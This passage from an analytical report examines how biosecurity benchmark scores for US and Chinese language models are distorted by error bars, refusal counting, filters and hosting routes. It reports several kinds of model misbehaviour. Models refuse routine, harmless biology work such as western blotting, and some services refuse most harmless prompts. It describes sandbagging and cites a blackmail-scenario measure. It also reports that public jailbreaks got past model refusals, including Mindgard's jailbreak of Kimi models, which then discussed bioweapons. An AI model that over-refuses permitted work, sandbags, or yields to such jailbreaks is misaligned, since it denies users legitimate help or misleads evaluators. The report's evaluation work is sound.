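| Human experts | 38.4% | 79.0% | 41.3% |

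Anything that lowers accuracy raises the safety score, so a parsing error would make a model look safer. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small and weak model, scores as by far the safest, and the human experts would score as less safe than any model in the lab's study. The average also hides a large difference between o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which was 12 points better on ProtocolQA but got less than half as many BioLP-Bench questions right.

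The figures are also more than a year old. Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 version of the report does not update them because it covers five other kinds of risk, not biology or chemistry.

*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a safety-testing toolkit from the same institute, has a related problem. It gives each model a "safety rate" on WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test that includes WMDP-Chem. The rates are 93.2% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, 55.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54.4% for DeepSeek-R1. These can hardly be plain error rates. A model that guessed on four-option questions would get about 75% wrong, so a 93.2% error rate would mean Kimi-K2-Thinking did far worse than chance. Shanghai AI Lab had also measured the same version of DeepSeek-R1 at 86.3% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Perhaps refusals or unreadable answers count as safe. If so, Kimi-K2-Thinking's high rate may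 be a poor measure of what it knows.

| Score | Tester | What a higher number indicates |
|---|---|---|
| VCT accuracy | Reflection AI | More knowledge of practical virology |
| BioTIER, dangerous requests | Reflection AI | More refusals |
| Biology safeguards, compliance | CAISI | More answers to sensitive requests |
| Protocol safety score | Shanghai AI Lab | More mistakes |
| WMDP safety rate | Zhang and colleagues | Unclear, perhaps a mixture of mistakes and refusals |

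### Error bars

Published scores often come with a margin, such as ±2.0, and testers use the same notation for different kinds of error. One kind comes from the choice of questions. A test is a sample of all the questions its authors could have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The typical size of that difference is the standard error. For a score $p$ on $N$ questions, it is about

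$$
\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.
$$

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52% on the 107 text-only questions of VCT-V2. The binomial standard error of that score is $\sqrt{0.52 \times 0.48 / 107} \approx 0.048$, or 4.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 42.5% to 61.5%.

Another kind of error comes from randomness in the model's answers, since a model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Reflection AI ran each model three times and pooled the attempts, so the 52% rests on 321 attempts. It is tempting to put 321 into the formula, which would give a standard error of 2.8 points. But the attempts cover only 107 different questions, so this understates the error. Separating the two kinds gives

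$$
\text{SE}^2 = \frac{V_q}{N} + \frac{V_r}{N R},
$$

where $R$ is the number of runs, $V_q$ is the variation between questions in the model's chance of a correct answer, and $V_r$ is the average variation between repeated attempts at the same question. The two variations add up to $p(1-p)$. More runs shrink only the term with $V_r$.

If DeepSeek V4 Pro always answers a given question the same way, $V_r$ is zero and the standard error stays at 4.8 points however often Reflection AI repeats the test. If the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly on a third of the questions, the error falls from 4.8 points with one run to about 4.3 with three and 4.0 with ten, but never below 3.9.

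SecureBio gives a margin of ±0.3 points for results over ten or more runs. This margin can only cover the randomness in the model's answers, so it indicates how closely another ten runs on the same questions would reproduce the average. The score on a different set of virology questions could vary much more. At a score of 52% on the full 322-question VCT, the choice of questions alone produces a standard error of about 2.8 points, and a test would need nearly 28,000 questions to bring that down to 0.3.

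Unlike SecureBio's margins, CAISI's reflect the choice of questions. CAISI reports GLM-5.2's score on GPQA-Diamond as 91.4% ±2.0, which is what the standard error formula gives for the test's 198 questions. GLM-5.2's half-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8 is therefore well within the error. SecureBio's ±0.3 leaves out this source of error, so the smaller margin doesn't show that SecureBio measured its models more precisely.

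Part of the error cancels when two models answer the same questions, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. GLM-5.2's 4.4-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro on VCT-V2 amounts to about five questions. If GLM-5.2 alone got 15 questions right, DeepSeek V4 Pro alone got another ten right, and the models had the same result on the rest, the standard error of the gap would be about 4.7 points, compared with 6.8 for separate sets of questions. That is still about as large as the lead. Calculating the actual standard error requires question-by-question results as well as total scores.

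These formulas also assume that the questions are independent. World-Class Biology groups its 96 questions into 46 research scenarios, and a model that misunderstands a scenario may get several questions wrong together. For Kimi K3's 47.9%, the standard error is 5.1 points under that assumption, but about 7.4 if the answers within each scenario are all right or all wrong together. Neither figure includes any bias in the jury, which more questions or runs would not reduce.

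## Refusals counted as wrong answers

Adding questions or runs also doesn't correct for refusals. On the VCT and two similar SecureBio tests, Reflection AI counts refusals as wrong answers. A model that could answer a question correctly but refuses therefore scores the same on it as a model that can't.

### The refusal formula and its limits

Suppose a model refuses a share $r$ of the questions and gets a share $a$ of the remaining ones right. If every refusal scores zero, the raw score is

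$$
S_{\text{raw}} = (1-r)\,a.
$$

Evaluators call $a$ on its own the refusal-corrected accuracy. A capability test is meant to find a different number, the score $C$ that the model would have reached if it had answered everything. That depends on $b$, the accuracy it would have had on the questions it refused:

$$
C = (1-r)\,a + r\,b.
$$

Nobody can observe $b$, but it can't be below 0 or above 1, so

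$$
(1-r)\,a \;\le\; C \;\le\; (1-r)\,a + r.
$$

Counting refusals as wrong can lower a model's score by at most its refusal rate. If a model refuses 2% of a test, the score drops by at most two points, less than most error bars in this field. If it refuses 40%, the raw score is a poor measure of what the model knows.

SecureBio's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the 96-question World-Class Biology test fall between these cases. GPT-5.4 refused about 15 questions (16%) and got 57.2% of the rest right. It scores about 48% if refusals count as wrong, and would have scored about 64% if it had answered every refused question correctly.

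SecureBio published figures for three other OpenAI models on the same test, including a pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.5. (A checkpoint is one fixed copy of a model's weights.) The formula gives these limits:

| Model | Refused | Correct among answered | Raw score | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 16% | 63.2% | 53.1% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 16% | 57.2% | 48.0% | 64.0% |
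| GPT-5.2 | about 16% | 56.2% | 47.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.5 checkpoint | 4.9% | 55.9% | 53.2% | 58.1% |

The last row treats SecureBio's 53.2% for GPT-5.5 as a raw score. This fits SecureBio's remark that the score was the second highest among frontier models, since three models beat it after correction for refusals. If SecureBio had already corrected the 53.2%, the raw score would be 50.6%, still ahead of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2.

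The ranking depends on how refusals are counted. GPT-5.5 comes last of the four by refusal-corrected accuracy, but by raw score it is level with GPT-5.2 Pro and five or six points ahead of the other two. To match GPT-5.5's raw score of 53.2%, GPT-5.4 would have needed to get about 32% of its refused questions right. If GPT-5.5 had also got half of its own refused questions right, GPT-5.4 would have needed about 48%. Either is possible, since GPT-5.4 got 57% of the questions it answered right. These scores therefore do not show which of the two knows more advanced biology.

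### Refusal rates on SecureBio's tests

Refusals distort scores more on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test than on World-Class Biology. The test covers laboratory work with pathogens that experts consider most open to misuse. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, while the GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused 0.1% and scored 64.7%. Both of the other models did better than that on the questions they answered. GPT-5.4 would therefore score at least 42% if refusals were counted as wrong and at least 77% if they were counted as right. For Opus 4, those two scores are at least 90 points apart, so the test shows almost nothing about its knowledge.

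Opus 4 also refused more than half of the questions in SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. These refusals are harder to explain because the test covers techniques that any molecular biology laboratory uses, such as western blotting, a standard way to detect a particular protein. The refusals therefore cannot closely reflect how dangerous the questions are.

*Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a study by the biology software company LatchBio, offers a likely reason why models refuse harmless biology tasks. LatchBio gave AI agents routine research tasks and others that concealed a hazard. Nearly every combination of model and agent software refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Refusal rates on the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.91 across models. LatchBio concluded that the wording of the tasks triggered the refusals, since the routine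 tasks were full of terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion".

SecureBio tested the GPT-5.5 checkpoint with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The GPT-5.4 results include refusals from such filters on BioTIER, and may include them on the knowledge tests too. The drop in refusal rate from 35% for GPT-5.4 to 0.1% for GPT-5.5 therefore does not show that OpenAI trained the newer model to be more willing to answer.

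In its charts, SecureBio fades the point for any model that refuses more than a quarter of a test's questions, and adds a warning sign if the model refuses more than 90%. A reader who copies only the score into a table loses these warnings.

### When refusal-corrected accuracy misleads

Dropping the refused questions looks like the fair solution, and it would be if the model refused at random. Then $b$ would equal $a$, and the refusal-corrected accuracy would match the score on the full test. In general, the correction is off by

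$$
a - C = r\,(a - b),
$$

so it flatters a model whose refused questions were harder than the rest. The error also grows with the refusal rate.

In a hypothetical test with 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, three models with the same knowledge would each get 80% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, or 60% overall, if they answered every question. But they refuse different questions.

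| Questions refused | Raw score | Refusal-corrected accuracy | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 30 of the hard ones | 51% | 73% | 51–81% |
| 30 of the easy ones | 36% | 51% | 36–66% |

The correction puts the second model's score 13 points too high and still leaves the third's nine points too low. Only the limits of each range are reliable, since both ranges contain the true 60%.

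On real biology tests, refused questions could be harder or easier than the rest. Questions about the most dangerous pathogens may require rarer knowledge, but those pathogens also tend to have a large published literature, which would make the questions easier for a model that has read it.

SecureBio's results suggest that, at least for Opus 4, the answered questions were easier than the refused ones. On both the human pathogen and molecular biology tests, Opus 4 scored higher on the questions it answered than GPT-5.5 did on nearly the whole test. Opus 4 could be better at these two subjects, but that seems less likely, because it dates from 2025 and GPT-5.5 beat every other model that SecureBio had tested on the VCT.

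Chance may also have raised Opus 4's score on the questions it answered. If the version of the human pathogen test that SecureBio used in April had about 100 questions, like the July release, Opus 4 answered fewer than ten of them in a typical run. A score of 70% on ten questions has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

Reflection AI warns of the same problem on World-Class Biology, where accuracy calculated without refusals may be based on different questions for each model. Testers could avoid this by comparing models only on the questions that all of them answered. But they would need question-by-question results, and one model that refuses very often could shrink the shared set to a handful. The shared set would also leave out the most sensitive questions, which matter most to a biosecurity test.

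### Refusals that contain part of the answer

The formula assumes that a refusal earns no credit. This is true on a multiple-choice test if a refusing model selects no options, but it can be false when the model works as an agent with tools and submits its work. In one DNA-design task, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint fully or partly refused 23% of SecureBio's attempts, but it usually submitted a partly correct answer even when it refused.

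SecureBio found more of this on ABLE, its set of nine tasks along a protein-design workflow. The checkpoint often declined the request and suggested a safer alternative, then carried out the alternative and produced much of what the original task asked for. In one task it made a refusal statement in every run and still scored above zero. SecureBio excludes runs with refusal statements from refusal-corrected accuracy, so that task has no corrected score.

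Published totals sometimes show that responses counted as refusals earned credit. If refusals earned nothing, a raw score could not exceed $1 - r$, the share of attempts without a refusal. SecureBio reports raw scores above that share on several ABLE tasks, so some of the refusals must have earned credit. On such tasks, the refusal-corrected figure leaves out evidence of capability, and a high refusal rate overstates how much the model withheld.

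Testers also define refusals differently. In the DNA-design tasks, SecureBio counts partial answers in which the model cites safety concerns. On World-Class Biology, Reflection AI counts only explicit statements that the model is unwilling to answer, but on BioTIER it also counts replies that offer only general background or safer alternatives. An evasive overview could therefore count as a refusal on BioTIER but as a wrong answer on World-Class Biology. Beam and the GPT-5.5 checkpoint both had a 4.9% refusal rate on World-Class Biology, but the two testers may not have counted the same behaviour.

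A model could also hold back without refusing, by giving a vague or deliberately wrong answer, which evaluators call sandbagging. A classifier that looks for explicit refusals would count such an answer as an ordinary mistake, so neither the raw score nor the score corrected for refusals would reveal it.

Anthropic checked for refusals in its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6. It drew 1,000 transcripts at random and had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade each one for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, according to the company's description quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6* by the commentator Zvi. Outsiders can run the same check on Chinese models if they keep the full transcripts.

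### Helpful-only models

US developers can avoid most of these difficulties by testing helpful-only models, which are internal versions trained or configured not to refuse. When the refusal rate $r$ is close to zero, the raw score, the corrected score and both limits are nearly the same.

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports running its automated chemical and biological tests on several training checkpoints and on a helpful-only version. For each test, it published the highest score as an estimate of the most the model can do. The highest VCT score was 59%, compared with 47% for Opus 4.8 and 56% for Mythos 5. Most other tests in the card use the final checkpoint with its safeguards in place, so two scores in the same card may come from differently prepared models.

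Publishing only the highest score makes comparisons harder because readers cannot see what the released version of Opus 5 scored on the VCT, or how many of the 59 points depend on removing refusals. The highest of several scores is also slightly inflated by luck. If four equally good checkpoints each had a random error of one point, the highest score would be about one point too high on average.

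Outside testers sometimes get the same kind of access. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers two versions of that OpenAI model, the checkpoint OpenAI intended to launch and a "railfree" (helpful-only) copy. Testing both shows what the model can answer and how much of that the launch version does not answer. SecureBio could make this comparison only because OpenAI supplied the railfree copy.

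A developer can skip the helpful-only version of a model when refusals are rare. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used a helpful-only version of o3 for the biology tests in an OpenAI study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the ordinary o3 for the cyber tests because it refused only 0.7% of the time, so refusals could have lowered its score by less than one percentage point.

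### Which side each practice favours

The usual comparison is between a US system card and an outside test of a Chinese model's released weights. The US score comes from a version without refusals, or from the best of several versions, while the Chinese score comes from a model that still has its trained refusals. Any refusal lowers only the Chinese score, which makes the US model look relatively more capable.

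This bias seems to be small for most Chinese models. On World-Class Biology, Beam's refusal rate of 4.9% was the second highest of the 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison. At least seven of the eight Chinese models therefore refused no more often than Beam, and refusals could have lowered their scores by at most 4.9 points. The effect is probably smaller, since Beam's score rose by only 1.9 points, from 37.9% to 39.8%, when Reflection AI left out its refusals. That was still enough to move Beam from eighth place to sixth.

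Reflection AI did not measure refusals on the VCT, the human pathogen test or the molecular biology test, so nobody can calculate the upper limits for those tests. It advises readers to interpret human pathogen scores alongside refusal rates, but it published no refusal rates for that test. The best indirect evidence comes from BioTIER, where none of the Chinese models in the comparison refused more than 35.9% of the dangerous requests. Refusals should be much rarer on the VCT, which leaves out openly hazardous material. It is less certain that they are rarer on the human pathogen test, because its subject is closer to BioTIER's.

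Low refusal rates are common among open-weight models, but not universal. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, even the most cautious open-weight model tested refused less than half of the dangerous requests. Reflection AI tested a partly newer set of models and found three that refused more than 60%, all from US companies: Meta's Muse Glimmer, Reflection AI's own Beam and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. When refusals count as wrong answers, testing open-weight models as released may therefore understate the capabilities of American models more than those of Chinese models.

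Wallace and colleagues encountered this problem with gpt-oss, the model family that includes GPT-OSS-120B. The released model scored 0.0 on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. With $r = 1$, the formula puts its capability anywhere between 0% and 100%. Some of the other models also refused, but the researchers took extra steps to get answers from them. The zero for gpt-oss therefore measures only its caution and can't be compared with the other models' scores, which measure knowledge.

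The same study compared helpful-only o3 with DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three Chinese models that the researchers did not retrain. They acknowledged that this underestimated the worst that the Chinese models could do. They expected most differences in the set-up to favour their own model, so if a rival still scored higher, they could be more confident that it was more capable. By the same reasoning, a Chinese model that refuses some questions and still beats a helpful-only US model on the same test probably knows more. If it loses by two or three points, it is unclear which model knows more.

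The bias reverses when an outsider tests the public version of a US model and counts its refusals as wrong. The US models in SecureBio's tests refused far more than the Chinese models in Reflection AI's tests, so this error can be much larger. GPT-5.4's raw score on World-Class Biology is about 48.0%, nearly the same as the 47.9% Reflection AI measured for Kimi K3. But GPT-5.4 could have reached 64% without refusals, while Kimi K3's upper limit would be about 53% if it refused no more than Beam did. The two testers also used different graders, so the scores would not be strictly comparable even without refusals.

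Counting refusals as wrong answers would severely distort results on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions, so its raw score cannot exceed 10%, while all 13 open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 48.3% and 61%. By raw score, each of those models would appear to know at least four times as much about dangerous pathogens as Opus 4.

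This mistake is easy to repeat with Anthropic's current releases. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1, which is available for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards. An outsider who can reach only Fable 5.1 would probably measure a lower biology score than someone with access to Mythos 5.1. Anyone comparing such a score with one for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 needs to know which configuration the tester used and how many questions it refused.

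## Hosted services with filters and downloaded weights without them

How restricted a Chinese model is also depends on how a tester reaches it. Kimi K3, for instance, is available through Moonshot's own service, through other companies that run the published weights, and as a download. The model is essentially the same in each case, but the filters around it differ, and they can change a score more than anything else covered so far.

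### Four routes to one model

| Route | Who runs the model | Trained refusals | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app | The developer | Yes | The developer's own, if any |
| Developer's API | The developer | Yes | The developer's own, if any, and perhaps not the same as the app's |
| Another company's host | A cloud company | Yes | Whatever that company adds, sometimes none |
| Self-run copy | The tester | Yes, unless someone removes them | None, unless the tester adds some |

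Trained refusals are part of the weights, so the model starts with them on all four routes. Whether there is also a filter depends on who runs the service. DeepSeek has described the filter in its own services, and an independent auditor found one on Moonshot's hosted Kimi K3. The auditor also reached Kimi K3 with no filter through Together, a US cloud company. An app may also give the model tools that the weights alone don't include, such as web search or a place to run code.

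Knowing which website a tester used does not always reveal whether the model was filtered. OpenRouter, for example, is a marketplace that forwards requests to companies hosting a model. The auditor used it to reach Moonshot's filtered service, but a tester who chose another host on OpenRouter could have reached an unfiltered copy.

Most people also can't host Kimi K3 themselves, because its 2.8 trillion parameters are far too many for a home computer. The closest they can get to using the weights without filters is through a hosting company such as Together.

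The public can use closed US models only through hosted services. The developer can switch off its filters for selected testers, as OpenAI did for SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5.

### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud APIs, but it downloaded the GLM and DeepSeek weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not use Z.ai's API, DeepSeek's API or any other company's hosted version of their models.

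CAISI also changed the filter settings on the US models from one part of the assessment to the other:

| | Capability tests | Safeguard tests |
|---|---|---|
| US models | Filters off | Filters on, as for the general public |
| Chinese models | No filters | No filters |

The trained refusals of every model stayed active throughout. CAISI did not test any copy from which someone had removed them.

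The capability tests therefore treat filters the same way on both sides. For instance, no filter lowered the GPQA-Diamond score of GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguard tests compare GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus, all with their public filters, against GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without filters.

In its biology tests, CAISI put its private set of sensitive questions to each model twice, once as written and once with a public jailbreak, a prompt shared online for getting past a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the US ones. It still answered more often than the US models with the jailbreak, and its answers contained more of the relevant detail. CAISI charts the rates but doesn't give the percentages in its text, so the size of the gap is hard to quote. The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less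 detailed, which is one reason CAISI calls the model moderately robust to them.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber questions, but none of ten tasks in which it had to work step by step towards exploiting a software flaw. A low rate of answers to direct questions may therefore be a poor guide to what the model does as an agent, and CAISI's biology test contains only questions.

There is a good case for CAISI's set-up because it compares what each release makes available to a determined member of the public. Someone who wants dangerous help from GLM-5.2 can download it and avoid any filter on Z.ai's service, but they cannot download GPT-5.5. Results from BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test, support this approach. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous requests in at least some of its ten runs, and using six models together raised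 the total only to 388. A single permissive model is enough to get around the refusals of the others, so the least protected route is the one that matters for misuse.

CAISI compared a filtered product with weights run without filters, so its result can't show whether Z.ai trained its model to be less cautious than OpenAI trained GPT-5.5. Many of GPT-5.5's refusals may have come from a filter. The result also doesn't describe what people see when they use Z.ai's own service. CAISI warns that tests through the Chinese companies' APIs or other hosts may give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

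CAISI ran a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users, but the copy did not match Z.ai's service in filters. The choice is defensible, since compression mainly affects ability and CAISI wanted to test the safeguards of a self-run copy. Still, the tested model exactly matches neither Z.ai's service nor the full-precision weights.

CAISI could have answered much of the objection with one more run. It had already used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with their filters off for the capability tests. Running the biology questions on those versions would have compared only the trained refusals of the US and Chinese models. The difference between the filtered and unfiltered US results would have shown how much of the gap came from filters.

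In 2025, CAISI also ran three DeepSeek models locally instead of using the company's API, according to Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025). With public jailbreaks, the models gave harmful answers in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for US models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese state narratives more often than US models did. Ticong points to an advantage of local copies here, because CAISI ran the weights itself and the behaviour must therefore come from the model, not from a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

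### How much US filters change refusal rates

BioTIER gives some idea of how much a missing filter could matter. Marshall and colleagues count a request as refused if the API returns a signal that a filter blocked it. Otherwise, three model graders vote on whether the answer contains what the user asked for. If the answer is empty, they grade the model's reasoning when it is available, and if both are empty, they record a refusal. The score therefore reflects both the model's trained behaviour and any filter on the API.

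On July 2, 2026, Marshall and colleagues tested four US models again with the same prompts and grading as in their earlier runs, which they label as May runs. The table gives the share of dangerous requests that each model refused:

| Model | May run | July run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

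Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the most. Its refusal rate rose by 28 points, apparently because Google put a filter in front of the model. None of its refusals came from the API in the first run, but almost all of them did in the second. The model still answered nearly all of the harmless requests, so the filter was not simply blocking all biology requests.

GLM-5.2, at 33.4%, was 12 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro in the first run and 40 points behind in the second, although GLM-5.2 had not changed. Over the same period, its gap with GPT-5.5 shrank from 34 points to 19. A copy of GLM-5.2 on a tester's own server will refuse about as often next year as it does today, but a US company can change the filters on its service at any time, perhaps without changing the model's name. CAISI's results for the US models therefore describe those services only at the time of testing.

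Filters may also explain some of the large differences between Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1% of the dangerous requests and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%, while the recent Opus models refused about 95%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gap to ASL-3, a set of extra protections that Anthropic applies to its most capable models. GLM-5.2 refused more of the requests than Sonnet 4, so an outsider who compared those two would conclude that the Chinese model was more cautious.

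SecureBio had the same problem with two OpenAI models. The pre-release GPT-5.5, without filters, refused fewer dangerous BioTIER requests than GPT-5.4 did with them, and SecureBio concluded that the result could not be used to predict how well GPT-5.5 would refuse once deployed. Later results from Marshall and colleagues partly fill this gap because they cover the public versions of both models. GPT-5.4 refused 73.3% in April, and GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% in its first run. The newer model was also somewhat more permissive on the public service, but the six-point difference could reflect changes to the filters as easily as changes to the model.

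### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its filter

DeepSeek has measured the effect of its own filter, a two-stage "risk control system" described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and a set of safety standards to another model, DeepSeek-V3, whose review determines whether the exchange is withdrawn. The downloadable weights include neither stage.

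DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, covering discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as unsafe, safe or a refusal. It then combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates and repeated the test.

| | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Unsafe answers, jailbreak | Refusals, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, no filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
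| R1, with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

Under jailbreaks, R1 was by far the least safe of these models without its filter and the safest with it. Someone testing the weights and someone testing the hosted service could therefore both publish accurate results and reach opposite conclusions about R1.

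The US models in the table were tested with whatever safeguards their services included. DeepSeek guesses that a strict filter explains why OpenAI's o1 refused 50.4% of the original questions. Comparing R1 without its filter to these models is therefore the same kind of comparison that CAISI made with GLM-5.2. An early outside study, *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reported that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini. The paper suggests that OpenAI's policy-violation feature, which detects unsafe requests, may explain part of the difference.

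DeepSeek's summary of public safety tests makes the filter look less important than it probably is. R1 averages 95.0% across six tests with the filter and 85.9% without it, but DeepSeek uses the same scores for five of the tests in both averages. Only the HarmBench score differs, at 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it. DeepSeek attributes much of the low HarmBench result to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics, which are unrelated to weapons.

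These results are also the developer's own, and they concern a model from early 2025. None of the four question categories is specific to biology, so the size of the effect on biological questions is unknown. A keyword filter could work better on those questions because pathogen names are easy to list, but it could also block many ordinary questions from biology students.

### Kimi K3 by two routes

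Agarwal's (2026) independent *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, a report for Anzen Research, did include biology questions. Two weeks after Moonshot released the weights, he tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, which he reached through OpenRouter, and on Together's copy of the official weights.

| Measure | Moonshot's service | Together's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | On | None |
| Reasoning before answering | On | Off |
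| Harmless prompts refused | 70% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe prompts refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Harmful behaviour in a blackmail scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty test score | 0.94 | 0.508 |

The prompts come from XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Kimi K3 looks extremely cautious on Moonshot's service, where it refuses most of the harmless requests as well as the unsafe ones. Together's copy refuses most unsafe requests but few harmless ones.

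The table can't isolate the filter's effect, however, because the two services also differed in reasoning. Agarwal tested Moonshot's service with reasoning on, meaning that the model worked through each problem before replying, and Together's copy with it off. Reasoning alone might explain the difference in honesty, for instance. Separating the two effects would take at least one more configuration, such as Together's copy with reasoning on.

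The filter is the more likely explanation for the refusals. Agarwal found that Moonshot's service returned an empty reply to most of the harmless XSTest prompts and to 93.1% of the benign questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. A filter that stops a request would probably produce an empty reply. A model can also return one if its reasoning uses up the length limit before it starts to answer, but that would not obviously happen more often on unsafe prompts than on harmless ones.

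A service's filter can greatly lower a model's score on a knowledge test. Agarwal reports that Kimi K3 answered 88.9% of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions correctly, almost certainly using the unfiltered copy. If Moonshot's service left 93.1% of those questions unanswered and a tester marked the blanks as wrong, the model could score at most 6.9%. That drop of more than 80 points is far larger than any effect of question sets, graders or trained refusals on a Chinese model's score, and it would make Kimi K3 look harmless to anyone who read only the score.

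The same distortion affects the score of a US model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions, leaving a raw score of 26.4%. On the 516 questions that got through, the model scored 65.1%. By the formula for refusals, its true score could be anywhere from 26.4% to 85.9%, and the top of that range is slightly above the 85.0% Agarwal measured for GPT-4o. Agarwal's margin of error for the 65.1%, from 62.4% to 67.7%, looks too narrow. With 516 questions, it should run from about 61% to 69%. The filter could explain most of the 62.5-point gap between the raw scores of Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3, but not all of it, since even 85.9% would leave Sonnet 4.6 three points behind.

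Outsiders can also lose access to a hosted service. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's API key for prohibited biological use after he sent it WMDP questions and used an OpenAI model to grade other biology answers. He found no sign that OpenAI had blocked individual answers before then, so his scores were probably unaffected. But a revoked key could stop another tester halfway through a comparison, whereas nobody can revoke access to weights on the tester's own machines.

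The audit's contrast between the two routes is probably real, because it is so large and the empty replies are easy to count, but the precise figures are less certain. Agarwal wrote the audit alone, and its limitations section is empty. He describes all logs as public in the opening summary, but the question-by-question results for Kimi K3 on WMDP are missing from the public files, so nobody else can check the 88.9%. Agarwal asked Moonshot for a response on August 6 and had not received one when he published four days later.

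### Mindgard's Kimi findings and Moonshot's reply

In September 2026, the AI security company Mindgard published findings about two Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Mint, citing the BBC, reported that after Mindgard jailbroke them, the models discussed biological weapons and assassinations and offered further ideas of their own. The findings raise the question of whether Mindgard used a hosted service or downloaded weights. Mindgard did not establish whether the information would work, so its findings concern the models' willingness to discuss these subjects and do not show whether either is near a US capability threshold.

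The dates suggest that Mindgard tested K3 Swarm on Moonshot's own service. Mindgard found the problem in July and emailed Moonshot on July 27, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian report on the same coverage. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights the same day, so Mindgard is very unlikely to have tested a downloaded copy.

It is less clear whether Mindgard tested Kimi K2.6 through a hosted service or on its own copy, because the weights were already public. Mindgard believed that hackers could use the jailbroken model to run code on the computing resources connected to it and to reach the internet. That sounds like a hosted service, since someone running their own copy would only be using their own computers. But Mindgard could also have connected its own copy to tools for running code and reaching the internet.

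What the jailbreak shows depends on how Mindgard accessed the model. If Mindgard used Moonshot's service, the jailbreak got past both the model's trained refusals and any filter Moonshot had in place. If it ran its own copy, the result would show only that the trained refusals could be bypassed, as CAISI had already shown for other Chinese models.

Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside testing, had begun an internal review and was in discussions with Mindgard. Mindgard complained that Moonshot had replied only after the BBC contacted it, about two months after the first email. In an email to Mindgard that it shared with the BBC, Moonshot said its model had generally shown a high refusal rate for such requests in internal evaluations.

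That claim is hard to reconcile with BioTIER, on which Kimi K2.6 refused less than 30% of the dangerous requests. It is more consistent with Agarwal's finding that Moonshot's service refused 98% of unsafe prompts, though those prompts were not specifically about biology. Moonshot may have tested its service with the filter on, or it may have used easier questions. Even a very high refusal rate on requests made without a jailbreak would not contradict Mindgard, because a jailbreak is meant to change how the model responds.

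Agarwal's and Mindgard's findings on Moonshot's service can both be right. A filter that blocks simple questions containing suspicious words may still miss a long, carefully constructed prompt. Moonshot may also have tightened its filter in the two weeks between Mindgard's email and the publication of Agarwal's audit. Moonshot could clear up much of this by publishing separate internal refusal rates for the service and the bare weights, as DeepSeek did for R1.

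## Model versions, compressed copies and sampling settings

Two testers who both avoid filters may still load different weights under the same model name, or the same weights at different precision. Even with identical copies, one tester may let the model use 32 times as much text as the other to work through a question.

### What a model's name covers

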